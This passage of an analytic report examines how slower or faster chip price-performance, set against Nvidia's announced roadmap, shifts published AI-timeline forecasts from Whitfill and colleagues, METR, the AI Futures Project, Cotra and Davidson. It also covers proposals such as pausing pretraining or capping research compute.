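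### Algorithms that slow down with compute

Whitfill and colleagues forecast METR's measurements of coding task length, known as time horizons, at a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Their theory has two equations:

horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute developers use for experiments. In the second equation, more experiments speed up progress, but every gain makes the next one harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles within months into growing λ/β times as fast, because only then do the top and bottom of the fraction grow together. If developers also keep the same split between training and experiments, then

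growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. The horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, so γ must have been constant, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

The test of this theory uses two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ mainly in training compute, because they come in several sizes but share nearly the same training methods. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. After allowing for each family's average level on each benchmark, a single slope explains 91% of the variation in 30 data points across about four OOMs. This rises to 95% with a correction for the larger Llama models, which had too little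 training data for their size. The estimate of γ is about 0.45.

The evidence is thin. Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, measured the Llama models less carefully than METR usually does, and found that the line flattens a little at the top. A bending curve fits slightly better (97%) and makes the forecast much more sensitive to a slowdown. With the curve, a slowdown means AI can do tasks that take a person a week seven years later than on the old trend, compared with two years later with the straight line.

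Separate evidence supports the idea that algorithmic progress depends on experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers first tried it on small models, where memory was rarely a problem, and its value became clear only when models grew. A lab limited to small experiments might have passed over it. In the interviews behind Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main obstacle to faster progress, even with advanced AI to help. Other algorithmic advances work equally well at small scale, so the dependence is only partial.

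Their forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029 uses OpenAI's spending projection to 2030, then holds growth at the 2029–2030 rate. It assumes throughout that FLOP per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025.

Their website lets users enter a path in dollars or in FLOP, but it converts dollars at the historical rate of chip progress, so a user who wants to change that rate has to enter FLOP. The effect can also be estimated by hand. Compute and the horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, so cutting compute growth by 0.057 OOM a year cuts horizon growth by about the same amount. On the old trend, that delays month-long tasks by about five months. On OpenAI's projection, the published delays imply that the horizon grows only about 0.2 OOM a year in the early 2030s. Slower chips would leave it 0.4 OOM short by 2033, and making that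 up would take roughly three years. The published dates are rounded, so the true delay could be a year longer or shorter.

### How lead times could slow spending

OpenAI's projection isn't the only reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. They are more likely to scale up in steps of about tenfold and check the returns each time. The steps take longer as they get bigger:

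| What a lab needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

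Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute investment adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its spending was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Longer lead times delay this to about 2035, lowering the average growth of its compute stock to about 1.6-fold a year.

Hardware progress accounts for a larger share of compute growth when spending grows more slowly. If price-performance improves at the central historical rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, it accounts for 29% of the growth in a lab's physical compute when the dollar value of its compute stock grows 2.2-fold a year, and 42% when that value grows 1.6-fold a year.

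Builders can sometimes beat the usual lead times. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size normally takes a year or two. A government could also pay for large projects in advance, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money. So far there is no sign of the slowdown in spending, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute budgets are both still growing faster than the 2.2-fold a year that the argument started from.

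### METR's model with eight parameters

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a deliberately simple forecast of when AI will automate AI research. As METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* explains, it keeps the basic idea of the AI Futures model but has 8 parameters where that model has 33. Software efficiency S improves at the rate

growth rate of S ∝ (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

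L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI does half the tasks, each remaining one gets twice as much human attention. f follows an S-shaped curve in effective compute, C × S. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, depending on a parameter for the speed of automation.

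The compute path is a fixed input, while the other inputs are drawn at random from their ranges. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold a year from 2030, with the rate falling slowly to 1.25-fold by 2058. The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. Kwa chose several conservative assumptions, such as that AI never automates 100% of the tasks.

In METR's sensitivity plot, the median date depends most on β, which controls how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and on the speed of automation. Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the date to 2034, and Kwa thinks dates after 2036 require both a high β and slow automation. The other parameters have modest effects. Even changing the relative weight of people and compute in research has little effect on the date, because both inputs are growing fast.

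The compute path is the same in every simulation, so the plot can't show the effect of slower chip progress. Running Kwa's equations with every parameter at the middle of its range gives 99% automation in August 2032, in line with the published median. Lowering compute growth by 0.057 OOM a year delays this by about 15 months, to late 2033. If chips improve slowly for three years and then return to the trend, the delay is about six months.

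Fifteen months is a large shift for a change that removes about a sixth of the growth in compute. The shift is this large because compute has 65% to 88% of the weight in Kwa's research equation, so slower chip progress also slows software progress. By 2032, half of the lost effective compute comes from slower software progress. Whitfill and colleagues describe the same mechanism, and it operates even while AI takes over nearly all the research tasks.

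Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless someone deliberately slows progress or it stalls, for example because compute and staff growth slow around 2030 and labs find no new way to spend their resources. Testing the model on past data would be hard because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

### The AI Futures Model and its moving dates

In the AI Futures model, compute trains the AI systems and runs the experiments that improve algorithms, and a small share of it runs the AIs that write code. A lower compute path therefore slows both training and research.

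AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how much each of these choices matters by comparing the new version with the one behind the AI 2027 scenario. The comparison uses a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The date moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

| Change to the model | Delay, years |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | about 2 |
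| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 |
| Slower growth of the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 |
| Compute for experiments now limits software research | about 1 |

Compute accounts for roughly one to two of the five years, since the third change also covers staff. The fourth change revises the theory, because the old version counted only people as an input to research.

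How the time horizon grows matters much more. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect each doubling of the horizon to take less extra effective compute than the last, because AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length. If every doubling takes the same amount, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moves five years later, to 2034. Kwa found that the parameter behind this assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049, which was one reason for building a model without it.

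The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026, and the dates moved earlier. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shifted some weight from time horizons to other evidence for how much effective compute the milestone needs. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In Anthropic's staff surveys, estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* sets the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20 and assumes that the uplift above 1 doubles every five months. If the estimate of 4 is accurate, uplift would reach 20 about 13 months after that survey. The forecast dates became only slightly earlier, partly because employees probably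 overestimate their own speedup.

The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

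They then kept only the simulations that matched the estimate. In this subset, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would rather rely on than the best human researchers, is February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 moves the median later, because growth in between then looks slower. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially.

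| Forecast | Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | November 2025 | Month-long coding tasks, 50% reliability | 2033 |
| METR | February 2026 | 99% automation of AI research | 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 |
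| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

The November revision came from new evidence about how much AI helps researchers, not from chips, and the filtering did not change the model's parameter ranges. The revision depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times the historical rate, AI would account for a speedup of about 1.2 times, and much of the case for 2027 would weaken. The group hasn't worked out why its model underestimated the speedup, and it calls its analysis of the error highly preliminary.

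### Why a six-week delay costs two to three days

In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei puts the delay at six weeks or more and calls it "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

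Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The delay has a small effect mainly because other research continues. Anthropic can keep testing new algorithms with help from its existing models. The training run that starts in January can use what researchers have learned in the meantime, which makes up part of the lost time. Developers can also keep improving a finished pretrained model through post-training, which is further training on specific skills. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to reach a Superhuman AI Researcher this way. If so,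 delaying the run would not delay that milestone.

Other measures slow research more because they affect more of the inputs, or affect them for longer. The AI Futures Project's estimates are:

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Wait 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

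A waiting period delays superintelligence by at least its own length because it applies to every new model. Each generation starts helping with research later, so the next one also arrives later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's takeoff model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delays are modest because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

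Cutting research compute has a much larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping the share of compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities at 15%, from January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute this way today, so the cap cuts the compute for its experiments, training and AI researchers by more than a factor of four, and the cut stays in place.

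A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Amodei also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Lifland's figure covers only the pretraining delay, so it leaves out the effect of those moves.

### How long the slowdown lasts and who does the research

Whitfill and colleagues find delays of years while Lifland finds a delay of days, partly because compute growth stays slow for different lengths of time. If a developer held all its compute constant for six weeks and then resumed its previous growth, the whole compute path would shift, and under Whitfill and colleagues' equations every later milestone would come about six weeks later. Their four-year delay comes from growth that slows around 2028 and never recovers, so the shortfall keeps increasing.

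The rest of the difference depends on whether AI takes over software research before compute growth slows. If the November forecast is right and a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in about a year, slower chips would leave a developer 0.057 OOM short by then. At twice the historical rate of progress, about 2.4 OOMs of effective compute a year, that shortfall means a delay of nine days. Even if algorithms fell behind by as much as chips did, the delay would be less than three weeks. The same slowdown in chips causes a delay of 15 months in Kwa's model and roughly three years on OpenAI's projected path.

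Whitfill and colleagues rule this case out by assumption and acknowledge that the forecast holds only until AI can improve software quickly without more compute, if that ever happens.

In the AI Futures model, that outcome is possible but not certain. The gains from automating coding shrink because the project runs short of compute for experiments. Better research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, could keep progress accelerating. In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's parameters, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed faster than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, and the project needed growing compute to keep going.

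Chip progress can therefore have little effect on the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher and still affect the date of superintelligence. If the automation of AI research stalls before it is complete, or if METR's estimate of the current speedup is too high, the forecast again resembles Kwa's, and a lasting slowdown in chip progress delays it by a year or more.

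## Replacing the historical trend with the roadmap

A roadmap covers only a few years, after which the forecast returns to a long-run growth rate. Using the roadmap therefore leaves price-performance some number of OOMs ahead of or behind the trend. As with any one-off gain, the median date moves by that number divided by the total growth rate at the crossing.

### What three fast years are worth

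Suppose the trend is Cotra's 0.12 OOM a year and a roadmap implies 0.25 OOM a year for three years. That is an optimistic reading, since it is roughly the rate at which 8-bit speed rose from the H100 to Rubin, with no allowance for Rubin's higher price. The gain is

3 × (0.25 − 0.12) = 0.39 OOM

or about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar. With chips at Cotra's rate, total growth is 1.12 OOM a year at recent rates, and the gain brings a milestone forward by about four months. After the spending limit, total growth is 0.253 OOM a year and the same gain is worth about a year and a half. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of the 2023 report on the FTM, puts total growth in Cotra's model at almost the same figure after the limit, 0.26 OOM a year, and at 0.36 before it. At 0.36, the gain is worth 13 months.

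A milestone that arrives before the three years are up benefits from only part of the gain. If it is one year away, chips are 0.13 OOM ahead of the historical trend by then, which brings the milestone forward by about six weeks.

### The roadmap path against the trend

The path built earlier from Nvidia's announced chips implies slower growth in price-performance. The table compares its growth since 2025 with the central historical trend of 0.14 OOM a year, starting both from the same level.

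| Year | Trend, OOMs since 2025 | Roadmap, Feynman's price rising more slowly than its speed | Roadmap, Feynman's price in step with its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2027 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2028 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 2029 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 2030 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The roadmap is behind the trend every year. It almost catches up in 2027, when buyers switch to Rubin, and by 2030 it is 0.12 or 0.34 OOM behind. Replacing the trend with this roadmap therefore gives a later forecast.

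To turn the shortfall into dates, we assume that the largest run reaches 10²⁷ effective FLOP in 2025, and that spending and algorithms grow at recent rates until 2030, then slow to the rates that apply after the spending limit. The lowest requirement in the table is close to Crox's for full automation. The middle one is the median that Davidson takes from Cotra's report, and the highest is far above that.

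| Training requirement, effective FLOP | Arrival on the trend | Roadmap, slower price | Roadmap, price in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³² (near) | mid-2029 | 1 month later | 3 months later |
| 10³⁵ (middle) | 2038 | 5 months later | 15 months later |
| 10³⁹ (late) | 2053 | 5 months later | 15 months later |

The delay is the same for the middle and late requirements, because the two forecasts grow at the same rate after 2030.

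Part of the shortfall comes from the choice of starting year. Nvidia's buyers had just moved to Blackwell in 2025, so a comparison that starts there leaves out the large gain from that move. If both lines start in 2024, when the H100 was the typical purchase, the slower-price path is only 0.04 OOM behind the trend in 2030, or about two months.

The result depends more on which historical trend the roadmap replaces. Replacing the 1.7-year doubling time delays a middle or late milestone by 12 to 20 months. Replacing the low rate, a doubling every three years, gives a result between four months earlier and eight months later, depending on Feynman's price.

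Rubin's price is also uncertain enough that the roadmap could put a late milestone either later or earlier than the trend does. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million for a Rubin rack, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Using these rack prices instead of chip prices in the slower-price path doubles the milestone's delay to ten months. But a source told Tom's Hardware that GB300 racks cost $6–6.5 million and that sellers were quoting $5–7 million for Rubin racks. On those figures, Rubin costs no more than the system it replaces, and the milestone arrives about four months earlier than on the trend. The source warned that many of the circulating quotes leave out a proper warranty.

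### The published median dates

Each published model has its own chip trend, so the same roadmap moves their medians by different amounts.

| Model | Median date | Shift with the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 spreadsheet | 2052 | 2 months to almost 2 years later |
| FTM, Monte Carlo runs | 2043 | 1 month earlier to 5 months later |
| METR's eight-parameter model | 2032 | 4 months to 1 year later |
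| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 | 2–3 days later |

These are hand estimates. The estimate for Cotra's model divides the shortfall against a 2.5-year doubling time by 0.13 OOM a year, the rate at which affordable compute grows around 2050. The FTM row uses the earlier rule that an OOM corresponds to about two years, and the METR row scales the earlier result for a three-year slowdown. In the last row, chips are about 0.02 OOM behind the trend in 2027, while effective compute grows by roughly 2.4 OOMs a year.

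A modeller who tries this in Cotra's spreadsheet should copy only the roadmap's growth since 2025. The roadmap path starts twelve times higher than the spreadsheet's path, so pasting in the whole path would bring the median forward by about eight years for reasons unrelated to the announced chips.

### Fixed budget, fixed chips or fixed power

All these results assume that developers spend the same amount on either path, so better chips add compute only by lowering the cost per operation. If developers run short of chips or electricity, a different measure of progress applies.

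The measures can diverge widely, as they did for the four-die version of Rubin Ultra. Its rack had 14 times the performance of a GB300 rack at about 5.25 times the price. Data Center Dynamics puts its power draw at 600 kW, compared with roughly 140 kW for the GB300 rack.

| What stays fixed | Calculation | Gain in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 14 ÷ 5.25 | 2.7-fold |
| Power | 14 × 140 ÷ 600 | 3.3-fold |
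| Number of dies | 14 ÷ 4 | 3.5-fold |
| Number of packages | 14 ÷ 2 | 7-fold |

The two-die chip that has reportedly replaced this design should have a similar gain per watt, but half the gain per package.

The version that assumes a fixed number of chips suits a period when factories can't keep up with demand. Davidson gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $100 billion on AI chips in 2022, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $10 billion a year. That buyer would have had to make do with less suitable chips. When supply is that tight, a developer gets a fixed number of chips whatever they cost, so the calculation depends on performance per chip and not on price.

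If the earlier purchase shares are taken as shares of chips, the average chip bought in 2030 is 8.2 times as fast in 8 bits as the average chip bought in 2025, a gain of 0.92 OOM. Epoch AI finds that the speed of the chips used in large training runs has grown 1.41-fold a year since 2018, or 0.75 OOM over five years. The roadmap is now 0.17 OOM ahead of this historical trend, but the lead depends on the data used for the trend. In data that start in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year, which puts the roadmap 0.11 OOM behind.

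The modeller also has to count either dies or packages consistently, since Nvidia has called both GPUs. Lockwood notes that the company renamed the 72-package Rubin rack "NVL144" in 2025 and went back to NVL72 in January 2026. Dividing the rack's performance by 144 would make Rubin look only 1.7 times as fast as a GB300, when the gain per package is 3.3-fold. This will get harder with Feynman, which The Next Platform expects to have at least eight dies per package, partly because the next generation of lithography machines can only print dies half as large.

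**Fixed power.** Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so over a shorter period a developer may have to work with the electricity it already has. Performance per watt then determines how much compute it gets. Watts per dollar of chips have stayed roughly flat, so performance per watt has grown at about the same rate as performance per dollar, 0.14 OOM a year. If Rubin matches the 3.3-fold gain calculated for Rubin Ultra, Feynman needs to do 1.6 times as much computation per watt as Rubin for the roadmap to match the trend in 2030. If Feynman does twice as much, the roadmap is 0.09 OOM ahead of the trend.

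Early tests suggest that Rubin's gains per megawatt and per dollar are similar. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report that engineering samples ran the language model DeepSeek R1 with 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200 rack and 5 times the performance per dollar. The tests ran a finished model, so the size of these gains is weak evidence about training.

| What stays fixed | Roadmap gain, 2025–2030, OOMs | Trend gain, OOMs | Near requirement | Middle and late requirements |
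|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, Feynman's price in step | 0.36 | 0.70 | 3 months later | 15 months later |
| Budget, Feynman's price rising more slowly | 0.58 | 0.70 | 1 month later | 5 months later |
| Power, Feynman twice as efficient as Rubin | 0.79 | 0.70 | 2 months earlier | 4 months earlier |
| Number of chips | 0.92 | 0.75 | 2–3 months earlier | 7 months earlier |

Shortages of chips and power are most likely to matter over the next few years, while money is the natural limit for a milestone in the 2040s or 2050s. A milestone expected soon might therefore arrive a couple of months early, and one expected decades from now is more likely to be delayed.

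### Counting better chips twice

The trend in training compute already includes decades of chip improvements, so a modeller can't simply add the roadmap to it. Epoch AI splits the growth since 2018 into faster chips (1.41-fold a year), more chips (1.69-fold) and longer training runs (1.53-fold). Faster chips account for about 27% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose training compute has grown fivefold a year (0.70 OOM), with 0.12 OOM of that coming from better chips, and a modeller expects the roadmap to raise the chip contribution to 0.25 OOM a year. The correct new total is 0.70 − 0.12 + 0.25, or 0.83 OOM a year. Adding 0.25 without subtracting 0.12 counts the historical chip progress twice and gives 0.95. After three years the error is 0.36 OOM, almost as large as the real gain of 0.39, so the forecast moves about twice as far as it should.

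The same mistake is easy to make with the models that take a compute path as input, because the path combines dollars and chips in a single number. The safe way to change the path is to multiply each year's value by a ratio:

new compute = old compute × (roadmap FLOP/$ ÷ trend FLOP/$)

On the roadmap path, the ratio for 2030 is 0.75 if Feynman's price rises slowly and 0.45 if it rises in step with speed. The ratio applies only to the compute a developer buys in 2030, and the total stock responds more slowly because older chips stay in use.

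Growth in other compute totals also includes gains from better chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and that the compute sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing the growth in compute sold by the 1.49-fold annual growth in price-performance gives spending growth of about 1.7-fold a year. A forecast based on planned data centres may need no added roadmap gain, because its compute figures already depend on which chips the builders will install. For example, Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

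Correcting only the hardware assumption could leave a larger error in the rest of the trend. If training runs stop getting longer around 2027, as Epoch AI expects, training compute in 2030 would be 0.44 OOM below the trend, more than the shortfall on either roadmap path.

### Davidson's shortcut and rising chip prices

Davidson's model avoids some of this bookkeeping by treating chips and dollars as interchangeable. The world's output of computing power can grow because factories make more chips or better ones. The *Takeoff speeds report* counts more chips as more dollars spent and better chips as more FLOP/$, which is exact only if the price of a chip stays constant. Davidson thinks this approximation is more accurate over long periods than short ones, and suggests that the newest chips may settle at around $10,000 each.

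Chip prices have instead risen. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so price-performance rose 37-fold. Under Davidson's assumption, the full 200-fold gain (2.3 OOMs) would count as an improvement in FLOP/$, although higher prices offset 0.7 OOMs of it.

If a modeller makes the same substitution with the roadmap, they enter a per-chip gain of 0.92 OOM by 2030 into a model that takes price-performance as its input, which grows by only 0.58 OOM on the slower-price path. The extra 0.34 OOM brings a late milestone forward by about 15 months, but all of it comes from money the developer would have had to spend.

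The shortcut does less harm in the FTM because the model depends mainly on total computation. If a chip's price doubles and buyers still take the same number, spending doubles, FLOP/$ halves, and total computation is unchanged. Davidson makes this argument about shortages, which the model deliberately leaves out by measuring investment in real chips and workers. The argument fails when the budget is fixed. A developer already spending 1% of GDP on a training run can't pay double, so it gets half the chips.

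Memory is a current example. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* puts the memory in a Rubin rack at about $2 million, a 435% rise over the GB300. If the memory still cost what it did in the older rack, the Rubin rack would cost about $6.2 million and a dollar would buy 26% more computation. That difference is 0.10 OOM, which would delay a late milestone by four to five months if memory stays expensive until then. Some of the increase pays for extra memory, so a return to normal prices would recover only part of the difference.

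A harder problem for the FTM is that it estimates the return on hardware research from FLOP/$, while its forecast of chip production is meant to count chips. Between 2006 and 2022, FLOP/$ for GPUs grew 28% a year and cumulative research grew 5.4%, which gives the return of 5.2. Using Epoch AI's growth in speed per chip instead gives a return of about 6.4, although the two datasets cover different years. To be consistent, the modeller would then have to lower the growth of chip production, because Davidson based it partly on chip companies' revenue, which also rises when prices do. Davidson expects the higher return to matter more than the slower production, but guesses that the net effect is fairly small. He admits that this part of the framework "feels conceptually confused" and suggests replacing FLOP/$ with FLOP per chip throughout.

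### Extending the roadmap rate for decades

Treating the roadmap's rate as the new long-run trend causes a much larger error. The next table again compares 0.25 and 0.12 OOM a year, with the same growth in spending and algorithms as before.

| Training requirement, effective FLOP | Arrival with chips at 0.12 | 0.25 for three years, then 0.12 | 0.25 for good | Years wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
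| 10³² | mid-2029 | 4 months earlier | 6 months earlier | 0.1 |
| 10³⁵ | 2039 | 1.5 years earlier | 4.9 years earlier | 3.4 |
| 10³⁹ | 2055 | 1.5 years earlier | 10.3 years earlier | 8.7 |

The mistake barely changes the date for the near requirement, but it brings the late one forward by ten years instead of a year and a half. The effect is similar in Cotra's spreadsheet. Using a rate of 0.25 for three years moves its median from 2052 to about 2049, while extending that rate indefinitely moves it to 2040.

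The same error can also make timelines too long. If Feynman's price rises in step with its speed, the roadmap path averages only 0.07 OOM a year from 2025 to 2030. Carrying that rate forward would delay the late requirement by nine and a half years, compared with 15 months if chips return to the central trend.

Several generations in a row that beat the price-performance trend in one number format would be a better reason to raise the long-run rate than Nvidia's move to annual releases. More frequent releases don't show that each dollar buys more compute. The step from Rubin to the four-die Rubin Ultra, for example, mostly added dies, and the cost would have risen with them. The H100 and Blackwell together did not beat the trend, since price-performance doubled only every 3.1 years from the A100 to the GB200.

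### Whether anyone has published this swap

No published timeline forecast appears to have replaced the historical trend with a chip roadmap and reported how far the median moved. Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* comes closest, but it extrapolates the historical 1.35-fold yearly gain in chip efficiency and uses Nvidia's plans only as a check. Dean's one adjustment raises the efficiency of the average chip made in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, an increase of 0.04 OOM. He makes it because AI companies design their own specialised chips, not because Nvidia's roadmap beats the trend.

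Whitfill and colleagues apply the same kind of test to a different input when they use OpenAI's spending projection. Davidson lists industry experts' near-term forecasts of FLOP/$ among the open questions for further research.
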